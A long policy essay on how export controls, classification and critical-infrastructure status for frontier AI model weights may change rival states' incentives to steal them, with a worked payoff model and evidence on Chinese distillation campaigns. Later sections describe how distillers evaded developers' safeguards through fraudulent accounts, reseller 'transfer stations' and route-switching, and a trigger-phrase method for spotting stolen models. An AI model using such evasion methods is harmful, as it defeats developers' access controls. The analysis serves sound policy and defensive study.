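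*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers volunteer a covered model for up to 30 days of government access before they release it to other trusted partners. They then choose those partners with the government. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. A foreign customer who is not a partner could wait considerably longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the release to partners.

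The order's policy statement includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of its operative sections requires a developer to guard its weights. The safeguards it mentions, on cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure, are conditions on the government's access to the model, and protect the developer from leaks by the government.

The order also states that its review section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Commerce Department still imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later, because it relied on export law. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, recounts that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, having limited it only at the government's request. A White House official insisted that no permission was "required or granted", according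 to the same article. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls the American system de facto licensing. The term describes the export letters well, but it fits the review process only to the extent that developers fear another letter.

The administration finalised its framework for reviewing AI models by early August but kept it confidential, and companies need not disclose whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government could widen or narrow the scope of review without public notice. The secrecy keeps rivals from learning the threshold, but lawful foreign buyers also cannot tell whether the next model will be held back.

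Contracts could impose security duties more directly. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys and to apply them to its suppliers. Lohn would extend the principle to subsidies and regulatory relief, with Congress demanding assurances that developers can protect their technology before it grants either. Such conditions bind only companies that want what the government offers. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman mentions the supply-chain-risk designation, alongside export controls, as an improvised tool. That designation marks a supplier as a danger to government buyers but does not protect the supplier's weights.

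### Declaring AI a strategic asset

In August 2026, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) updated the official list of critical and emerging technologies, which it describes as technologies that are or may become critically important to national security. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the list has 15 areas, and one of them, AI and autonomy, includes foundation models, the large general-purpose models at the frontier, as a subfield. The strategy calls for agencies to give these areas a dedicated focus in their research. It contains no instruction for developers to secure their weights or refuse foreign customers.

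The same strategy warns that potential adversaries are trying to steal American emerging technologies. Beijing probably didn't need this document to learn that frontier models are valuable, since their developers advertise them worldwide. The warning could still matter if it led to a listing or a new law, but the effects would then come from the listing or law itself.

### Three models

If a developer licenses a model for finding software flaws only to American hospitals, banks and power companies, its customers belong to critical infrastructure sectors, but serving them does not make the model critical infrastructure. The June order encourages such arrangements by telling CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that trusted partners may have to disclose sensitive information to the government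 in return.

Foreign customers cannot use this model solely because the developer has chosen not to sell to them, and it could change its mind. The developer's only security duties are those in its contracts. The weights stay with the developer if customers send questions over the internet, but hundreds of hospitals and utilities hold copies if the developer installs the model on their machines.

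In April 2026, when Anthropic was offering an earlier version of Mythos only to selected partners, Lohn testified that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. If he was right, Anthropic's own decision to limit access had created a motive for theft before Commerce issued any export order.

A laboratory might instead finish a model, tell nobody and use it only for its own research. The weights could be the company's most valuable file, yet none of the five acts would necessarily affect them. The company is not exporting them. The June order allows a developer to ask whether a model under development is covered but does not require it to ask, and the 30-day window is meant for planned releases. Staff need no clearances because the company's secrecy is not formal classification. An employee who stole the weights for a foreign government would still commit economic espionage,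 since that crime does not depend on a designation. Formal classification would protect the weights better, but it might also reveal the project if foreign researchers suddenly had to leave it.

The government can restrict little about a model once its weights are public. The export rules exclude published weights, and classifying a file that thousands of people have downloaded would not remove their copies. The NSA could presumably test Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, and find that it passed the threshold, but the June order would give officials no way to withdraw it. Critical infrastructure status could still make sense for open weights, because a hospital that relies on such a model needs a working copy that nobody has tampered with. The August strategy does not mention open weights, as The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves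 open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) observes.

### China's October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of controlled exports. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds that the draft would require a licence to export a large model's weights, unpublished source code and training methods if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or number of calls. According to Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft concerns models trained on "important data", a broad category of information whose leak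 could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

The first test uses the same threshold that BIS used in 2025. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four Chinese models had at least two trillion weights, so the second test would matter sooner. The top-ten test could cover many more models, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking body and ranking highly on one narrow measure might be enough.

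Suppose a German carmaker wants to use a closed Alibaba model that has three trillion weights and is covered by the draft. If the carmaker sends its questions to servers in China, Alibaba needs no licence, because the draft doesn't restrict use through websites, apps and online services. If Alibaba runs the model in its own data centre in Frankfurt, that counts as an export, though it could qualify for an automatic licence. If Alibaba installs the model on the carmaker's servers, it needs an ordinary licence.

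The draft is close to the American control of January 2025, which also covered the weights file but not remote use or published weights. It is nearly the opposite of Commerce's June 2026 letters, which cut off foreign users who had never received the file. It is also milder than what Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July. According to Hogue-Spears, the officials considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models.

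Part of China's draft export controls resembles classification more than export licensing. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban outright the export of core technology for models trained on key sensitive national data, and for AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. A rival government would have no lawful way to obtain weights covered by the ban.

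Consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register any covered transfer of ownership, licence to a foreign party or change to foreign control, including deals already under way. ChinaTalk interprets the rule on changes to foreign control as a response to Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Beijing forced Meta to undo the purchase.

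The rules are less clear for future open-weight models. Technology that is already public is exempt, and the government promises simplified procedures, including automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. But the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may include publishing weights, according to ChinaTalk. Developers therefore have a reason to publish their largest models before the final list takes effect.

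## The argument that designation raises the payoff from theft

The argument that restricting model weights gives rival states a stronger reason to steal them depends on four premises:

1. Designation closes lawful routes to a model. This worsens a rival's outside option, the best it can obtain without stealing the weights.
2. Designation makes the weights more valuable to hold, or reveals how valuable they already were.
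3. Designation does not make theft difficult or costly enough to offset those changes.
4. States respond to such incentives, putting more effort into a theft when they stand to gain more from it.

According to this argument, designation leads rival states to try harder to steal weights because it worsens their alternatives to theft or makes the weights more valuable. Either change alone would increase the gain from theft. The argument fails if security improves enough, or if states choose what to steal for reasons other than this gain.

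### Support for the premises

Writers have mostly defended these premises separately, and often about technologies other than AI models. The political scientist Akoto links denial to theft most directly in *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage*. He argues, about American trade policy in general, that cutting off technology probably pushes Chinese intelligence agencies to work harder at stealing what they cannot buy.

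CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a similar connection for AI. American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment left China short of computing power, and the Communist Party and Chinese developers have tried to make up for it by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, making their own, and using industrial espionage and distillation. This supports the idea that states respond to denial, but it also shows that theft is only one possible response.

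The same idea appears in the title of a Washington report, "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". Xiao discusses the report in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* and observes that such beliefs increasingly shape American policy, whether or not the evidence fully supports them.

Designation could raise the payoff from stealing a model's weights if it led a government to move them into a national laboratory for safekeeping. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns about developing frontier AI in the same place as sensitive government research. An intruder looking for commercial AI secrets there could also obtain intelligence on nuclear-related capabilities. The move would therefore give spies two reasons to break in, although the laboratory might also be much harder to enter.

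Officials may also reveal a model's value without changing it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the justification for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which concerned technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". This wording closely follows the section of ECRA that the Commerce Department relied on, so it probably reveals little by itself, although a foreign intelligence service could take it as confirmation that the models were worth having. Cutting off every foreign user of a new product is a stronger signal, because a government would not normally do so much damage to a leading American company without a reason. But the order revealed only how worried officials were, and they could have been wrong about what the model added.

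Arnold (2025), who calls for much stronger security in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. The Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable and Mythos in a day. If a government cuts off lawful access immediately but takes several years to improve security, a rival has a stronger incentive to steal in the meantime, even if the finished defences would eventually prevent theft.

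Export controls might also make theft easier. Stephen Tan and George Yin argued this about chips in *The Cold War Sideshow Includes Economic Espionage with Chinese Characteristics* (The National Interest, 2020). They estimated that one American rule cost the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC about $5 billion in revenue from Huawei. A company that loses such a customer has less money to keep its best engineers, and a Chinese rival can recruit them or buy the weakened company. Tan and Yin did not want to abandon export controls, but suggested subsidizing companies that lose business. The closest equivalent for model weights would be a foreign cloud company that hosts an American model and loses many of its customers. The leading American developers have so far had little trouble raising money, so losing customers to export controls seems less likely to weaken them.

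### A simple model of the decision

A small model shows how the premises fit together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a state is deciding whether to attempt one theft, and that a failed attempt leaves its outside option intact. Its gain from making the attempt is

G = p(V − A) − c − F

- V is the value to the state of holding the weights.
- A is the value of its outside option, such as buying access, using an open-weight model or building its own.
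- p is the chance that the theft succeeds.
- c is the cost of the operation, including staff, time and any secret software flaws that the attackers use up.
- F is the expected penalty, meaning the harm from sanctions, indictments or retaliation multiplied by the chance that they follow. A penalty worth 20 that follows one attempt in four gives an F of 5.

G is the average payoff from attempting the theft minus the payoff from doing nothing. A state that attempts the theft gets V if it succeeds and A if it fails, and incurs c and F either way, so its average payoff is pV + (1 − p)A − c − F. If it does nothing, it gets A. A successful theft therefore gains the state only V − A, before c and F, so a state that would have had a good model anyway gains less.

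Let p be 0.3, c and F be 5 each, V be 100 and A be 60. The state has a 0.3 chance of gaining 40, which gives an expected gain of 12. Subtracting c and F leaves G at 2. The table shows what happens when some of these numbers change while c and F stay the same.

| Situation | V | A | p | Average result with an attempt | Result without one | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 0.3 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
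| Outside option gets worse | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 41 | 30 | 11 |
| Weights become more valuable | 120 | 60 | 0.3 | 68 | 60 | 8 |
| Outside option gets worse and security improves | 100 | 30 | 0.1 | 27 | 30 | −3 |

Setting G to zero gives the break-even chance of success, (c + F)/(V − A). With A at 60, the state needs at least a 0.25 chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If A falls to 30, it needs only about 0.14.

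The model also shows how much security is "enough" in the premise about security. If designation cuts A from 60 to 30, the defender has to reduce p from 0.3 to about 0.17 just to return G to its starting value of 2. Penalties could also do this, but F would have to rise from 5 to 14. Just Security finds that developers' technical defences have not changed the incentives behind Chinese distillation, and calls for government action. Sanctions on the companies responsible would be one way to raise F, though they are easier to impose on a company that sells its products abroad than on an intelligence service.

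### Relative and absolute payoff

A theft can become more attractive for two reasons that people often confuse: the alternatives have become worse, or the theft itself yields more.

When A falls from 60 to 30, a successful thief still gets weights worth 100, but the average result of an attempt falls from 62 to 41 because a failed thief is left with less. An attempt looks better only because the result of doing nothing falls further, from 60 to 30. When V rises from 100 to 120, by contrast, a successful theft yields more, and the average result of an attempt rises from 62 to 68.

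In this model, closing a lawful route can never leave the rival better off, even if the rival responds by stealing. A government might therefore reasonably accept more attempted thefts if it mainly wants to limit the rival's capabilities. It should be more worried if its main fear is losing the file, because it has no control over a stolen copy.

These two aims can conflict. Suppose the operation costs 8 instead of 5. With A at 60, G is −1, so the state does not try to steal the weights. With A at 30, G is 8, so it tries, with a 0.3 chance of obtaining the file. Its average result still falls, from 60 to 38. The control has weakened the rival, but it has also put the weights at risk when they were not before. Whether the control is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is if the rival holds the weights than if it uses the model through the developer's computers.

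A rise in V has no such benefit for the defender. If the weights have become more useful, the rival gains more from each successful theft. If officials have only revealed the weights' value, the rival gains no more from a successful theft than before, but is more likely to attempt one. The second case requires the rival to have underestimated the model, which is hard to believe when the developer publishes its test results.

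### Controls on files and controls on access

An export control lowers A only if it takes away something a state could otherwise have had. The January 2025 control on weights probably took nothing from China, because no leading American developer is known to have been selling closed weights to Chinese companies. Those companies could still download open-weight models, train their own and buy whatever access they could before. In the worked example, A stays at 60 and G stays at 2, unless the listing itself made the weights look more valuable.

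The same control could in principle have lowered A for India, whose companies might otherwise have bought weights to run on their own machines, but BIS stopped enforcing it after four months.

BIS reasoned similarly when it decided which weights to leave uncontrolled. In a passage quoted in the online essay *The Open-Weight Paradox*, it said a hostile actor would have "no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models" when better ones were free to download. In the model, this means that V is no greater than A, so even a thief certain to succeed would gain nothing and still incur c and F. The reasoning is sound for overall ability, which BIS meant to measure. However, a closed model that is weaker overall might still be the best at finding software flaws, and a state could want it for that alone.

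The June 2026 letters were different because they cut off access that people were using. A Toronto company that had relied on Fable had to settle for another model, so its A fell. The effect on China was probably smaller, since Anthropic already refused customers there. Other American developers were less strict. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. An order against those services would have closed a lawful route that Chinese companies used.

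Even then, A would fall only to the value of the next-best option. If access to an American model is worth 60 to a state and the best open-weight model is worth 55, an order ending that access lowers A by 5 and raises G from 2 to 3.5. A would fall to 30 only if the state had no good substitute.

China has good substitutes. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. Losing access to one American model may therefore hardly change A for ordinary office work. It could change A much more for an ability that has improved sharply in the past few months, as hacking did with Mythos.

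A state also has to consider how long its access will last. Suppose access worth 60 has a one-in-three chance of being cut off, which would leave the state with an option worth 30. A then averages 50, and G is 5. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable after 18 days, too soon for most states to plan and carry out a major theft. But foreign governments now know that another letter could arrive at any time, so the restored access may be worth less to them than it was in early June. Lohn thinks fear of losing foreign technology in a crisis may already be one reason China avoids depending on it.

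Distillation belongs in A as well. If Washington stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, it would protect the developers' investment but also remove one of China's better alternatives to stealing the weights.

Chip controls have a less certain effect because they act on both V and A. A state with fewer chips finds it harder to train a good model, but also harder to run a stolen one. If a shortage lowered both values by 30, V would be 70 and A would be 30, and G would still be 2. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* predicts that heavy American investment and the compounding effects of chip controls will preserve or even widen the American lead. If the lead widens and the rival still has enough chips to run one stolen model, V − A grows, so the controls increase the incentive to steal the weights.

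The argument is therefore strongest against an order that stops foreign access without improving security. Critical infrastructure status leaves lawful access open and may bring some help with defence, so it could make theft less attractive. Classification is the hardest case to judge, because it would lower A and confirm that the material is valuable, but would also make theft harder. If it lowered p to 0.1, theft would no longer be worthwhile, as the last row of the table shows.

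### Whether rivals would steal the weights anyway

Many people who want stronger protection for weights reject the argument because they think the best models are so valuable that rival states will try to steal them whatever their legal status. They therefore see no benefit in withholding designation, whereas designation might bring better security. Arnold thinks Chinese intelligence services are very likely already targeting American laboratories, and wants the government to treat those laboratories as strategic national assets. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares the secrets of artificial general intelligence to the blueprints of a stealth bomber or a nuclear submarine. He argues that all the money spent on developing the technology will be wasted if China can simply steal the weights.

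A good deal of evidence supports this view. Yusuf Mahmood told Congress in April 2026 that economic theft and espionage are perennial Chinese methods. CSIS reports that FBI officials have warned that China and other states are targeting American AI companies. It also reports that OpenAI has disclosed that intruders breached its internal systems looking for details of its model designs.

*China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. This activity began before the United States had any export control on weights, so export status cannot have been its original cause, and it continued while BIS declined to enforce a control. But distillation works through access to a running model, so it shows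 strong demand for American capabilities, not how often anyone tries to take the weights.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) addresses weights theft more directly, though only in games. It reports on simulations of an international AI race, in which stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common actions in every game. Players who had neglected security often discovered late in the game that they had lost their advantage. The results show that informed people regard theft as an obvious move, but a player risks much less than a government does.

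The payoff model can account for this objection. If V is 500 instead of 100, G is 122 when A is 60 and 131 when A is 30. The state attempts the theft in both cases, so its decision does not depend on whether the lawful route is open. Closing the route changes the decision only when theft is close to breaking even.

However, a state also decides how hard to try. An intelligence service has a limited number of skilled teams and many possible targets, so a rise in G could lead it to move a team from a jet-engine maker to an AI laboratory, use a more valuable software flaw, or accept a greater risk of exposure. Opponents must show that rivals are already trying as hard as they can to defeat the argument completely, and evidence that rivals are trying is not enough. Lohn testified in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently, and he still called its incentives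 mixed. If he was right, those incentives could still grow.

Akoto's research partly supports the opponents. He finds that similarity between two countries' advanced industries predicts cyber espionage between them better than one country's dependence on the other does. If technological rivalry is the main cause, selling a rival more access will not end the spying. Akoto still expects denying access to make it worse. Both could be true if rivalry explains who steals from whom and denial affects how much they steal, but his finding about rivalry does not itself show that denial has this effect.

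### What the model leaves out

The model includes only one state, but several may try to steal the same weights. If three states each make an independent attempt with a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.66. The thief might then share the file with an ally or sell it, which would improve other states' outside options without any change in American law. A worldwide order also affects friendly countries such as Canada and France, but they have alliances to protect, so F is far higher for them and theft is unlikely to be worthwhile.

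A state can also try more than once. If every attempt has the same cost and chance of success, repetition does not make a losing theft worthwhile. But attackers often learn something about the network from a first attempt, and some of their tools may still work. Take the last row of the table, where G is −3, and suppose that each later attempt costs 4 in total instead of 10. If the first attempt fails, a second is then worth 3, and if that also fails, so is a third. A campaign of up to three attempts therefore has an average gain of about 2. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, suggests that attackers might get only one chance, but would not be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. A defender who notices the first attempt and removes the weakness can make later ones more expensive.

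Banerjee also describes a way to catch a thief who uses the model openly. A developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any suspicious service. A state that sold the stolen model to the public would risk exposure, while one that used it only inside an intelligence agency would not face this test. The formal model uses the same F whether the theft succeeds or fails and the same V for every use, so it doesn't capture this difference.

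Another simplification is that a failed theft leaves A intact. Suppose the developer responds to a failed attack by closing accounts, which lowers the state's outside option from 60 to 50. The state then has a 0.7 chance of losing 10, so G falls from 2 to −5. Lawful access can therefore deter theft, because the state risks losing it. Once the government has cut off access, neither it nor the developer can threaten to do so. This strengthens the case against closing lawful routes, provided someone can identify the attacker.

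But lawful access may help a thief. A customer can study how a company's systems behave, and staff who work with a foreign partner may be easier to approach. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese actors acquire AI tools, chips and models through lawful and illicit channels at the same time. Buying and stealing are not always substitutes, and closing a lawful route could lower p as well as A.

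Agencies and officials within a state also have their own aims, so the state does not decide as a single calculating buyer. An intelligence service may earn credit for obtaining the weights even if a free model would have served the country almost as well. An industry ministry may refuse to buy foreign services because it wants domestic companies to grow, in which case an American offer adds little to A, however good the product. Officials ordered by their leaders to obtain frontier models may go ahead with the theft even when G is negative.

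Finally, the model includes only two choices, theft and the existing outside option. A state could instead spend more on improving its own models. This option may remain open even under tight controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, partly because smuggling is reportedly widespread. A state that feared falling permanently behind might also consider an attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) examines an American government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Rivals may keep pace by stealing from the project, but if espionage is impossible, they may attack it instead.

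## Lawful and illicit routes to frontier models

The argument's first premise is that designation closes lawful routes to a model. China is the rival American officials mostly have in mind, and the developers and the Chinese government had already blocked most lawful routes from China to the best closed American models before BIS wrote its first control on weights.

### What a Chinese buyer could lawfully obtain

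It is unclear whether any American developer ever offered closed weights to a Chinese company. Such an offer would have been strange, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not serve customers in mainland China even with models hosted on the companies' own computers, where they could close an account that caused trouble.

Beijing also blocks the leading American chatbots, and it requires companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to register their models. An office worker in Shanghai who wanted to use ChatGPT in 2024 therefore faced two barriers, neither imposed by American export law.

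Chinese companies had a better lawful route through their subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times in July 2026 that they had served such subsidiaries in Singapore. The sales broke no US law, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. The Pentagon lists the parent companies, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as having links to the Chinese military, but the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court.

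OpenAI told the newspaper that nationality alone should not decide who gets access. It serves some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can enforce safeguards and watch for distillation. Google allows use in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation. According to *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매*, 최's report for the Korean news agency Newspim, Anthropic refuses Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, and around the start of July it closed a loophole some of them had been using.

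In May 2026, a software team at Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for example, could pay OpenAI or Google for help with its code, but Anthropic would have turned it away. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable and Mythos therefore did not reduce the team's access. The team did lose access that month when OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba from its programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. OpenAI suspected these users of distillation and did not need a designation to suspend them.

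Open-weight models and published research stayed available because the EAR exclude both. A Chinese laboratory can download OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models as easily as anyone else, and many of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Published research helps less with the newest closed models, because their developers reveal little about how they trained them.

A Chinese intelligence agency had fewer lawful options than a company, because American exporters already needed a licence to supply military-intelligence users in China. But American law could not stop the agency from downloading an open-weight model or asking a Chinese developer for a closed one.

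| Route | Before January 2025 | 12 to 30 June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | No licence rule aimed at weights | Licence required on paper for the most advanced models, and by letter for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Apparently no licence needed for most civilian buyers, if a developer were willing to sell |
| Access from mainland China | Developers and Beijing block it | No change | No change |
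| Access through a foreign subsidiary | Each developer decides | Each developer decides, except that nobody can use Fable or Mythos until Commerce relaxes its order | Each developer decides |
| Open-weight models | Free to download | No change | No change |
| Published research | Free to read | No change | No change |

The premise that designation closes lawful routes is therefore much more accurate for a customer in Canada or India than for one in China. It would become accurate for China if the US government adopted a proposal by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls under President Biden. He wants it to bar developers from supplying frontier models to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

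### Illicit routes

People whom a developer refuses to serve may still get access under a false identity or through a reseller. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described a grey market of such resellers, which are known in China as "transfer stations", in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. A transfer station forwards its customers' requests so that the developer cannot easily tell who sent them or from where.

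Some of these customers just want to use the model. MiniMax, one of the Chinese developers the agencies accuse, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code for its programming. It also tried to convince the tool that it was a MiniMax product.

Distillers need the same kind of access but far more of it, so they spread their requests over many accounts and providers. A company can also distil through an account in its own name, in which case it breaks its contract with the developer without lying about its identity.

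Insiders and intruders can take model weights and internal documents that a customer account doesn't provide. An employee with the right permissions might copy them, as the Google engineer Linwei Ding did with confidential files about the company's AI data centres. An intruder can try to get the same material from outside, without recruiting an employee.

### Evidence on distillation

The clearest numbers come from the American developers' own disclosures. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The website Dear Hueman attributes 13 million of these to MiniMax,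 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In a June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the Atlantic Council. That is more than Anthropic had attributed to the other three companies combined.

The February totals average about 670 exchanges per account and the June totals about 1,150, which a busy programmer might reach in a few months. A developer that looks at one account at a time could easily miss the campaign, so it has to look for many accounts that behave alike. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the signs that the agencies recommend watching for, including use around the clock.

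The September advisory added StepFun and Z.AI to the companies the developers had already named. The agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They say Alibaba wanted software engineering and customer-service dialogue, while StepFun wanted coding and the ability to carry out tasks independently. Z.AI, according to the agencies, had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' step-by-step reasoning.

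The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", which is hard to accept if they mean the quantity of training text. If each of Alibaba's 29 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 58 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 250 times as many, according to its technical report. Distilled answers can still matter more than their quantity suggests, because developers normally use them late in training to teach a model that already writes fluently how to work through hard problems. The company still has to pay for the expensive early stage itself.

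The agencies also object that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. But Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for the output of its mid-sized Claude models in 2025, so even 58 billion tokens would have cost only $870,000. The distiller saves more by avoiding work such as paying experts to write worked solutions or developing a model good enough to produce them.

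Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, which came out that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have downloaded. These errors don't undermine the main accusation, because the developers had already made it from their own account records, but they are a reason not to rely on the model-by-model lists.

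The agencies believe that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out is weaker than direction. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to copy a better product, so their distillation is poor evidence of how an intelligence service would decide whether stealing weights is worthwhile. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

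### The Kimi K3 accusation

Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, he accused Moonshot of building an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia GB300 chips, which US rules keep from China, and of using such chips in Thailand, probably for training. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable.

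Outsiders could not check the government's information, but they could test K3 themselves. A circulated screenshot showed K3 introducing itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. It does not show which Claude model wrote the text or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately, because people have posted many conversations with Claude online.

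Liu, in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, reports that Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied distillation in an interview with Chinese state media two days before Kratsios's announcement. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes a post in which another employee, Randy Xian, ridiculed the charge. Xian wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, also found the timeline unconvincing and thought that distillation alone could not explain how well K3 performed.

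Xian left out the roughly three days in June when Fable was available before the Commerce Department's order, and a distiller could have used those days too. More importantly, Moonshot did not need to train all of K3 on Fable's answers. It could have added them in the last stage of training, which can take only days. The short interval makes it very unlikely that Fable accounts for most of K3's abilities, but Fable could still have improved some of them.

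Even if Moonshot did it, people disagree about whether this was theft. Several experts Shen cites argue that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration accepts small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, but treats industrial-scale distillation as theft if the company used fraudulent accounts, evaded access limits or broke the developer's terms. On this view, the offence is how the company obtained the model's answers, since authorised distillers train on them in the same way.

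China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation and called it a double standard, claiming that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, observes that the ministry both rejects the charge and argues that the practice is widespread in both countries. In May, a centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai had similarly described distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. If distillation is as ordinary as the ministry and the Fudan centre maintain, Moonshot would have had little reason to avoid it, though that does not prove that it distilled Fable.

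### What distillation and stolen weights each provide

A distiller designs its own model. It can choose a size that suits its chips, combine the strengths of several American models, and collect new answers whenever a developer releases a better one. Its engineers also gain experience in training models, which they would not get from a stolen file. The distiller can then sell or publish the result. Moonshot offered K3's weights publicly, whereas a thief who published Fable's weights would reveal the theft.

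But distillation can copy only what appears in the original model's answers. Because of Fable's cybersecurity filters, someone with 10,000 fake accounts could have collected any amount of ordinary code but very few working attacks. Fable and Mythos shared the same underlying model, so a thief who copied its weights would presumably have obtained the hacking ability that the filters blocked.

A distiller also cannot be sure that its data is good. The agencies advise developers to alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, or to switch them to a weaker model. The Next Web objects that an honest customer who is wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A real distiller faces the same uncertainty and may train for months on deliberately spoiled data, a problem that a thief with the weights file does not have.

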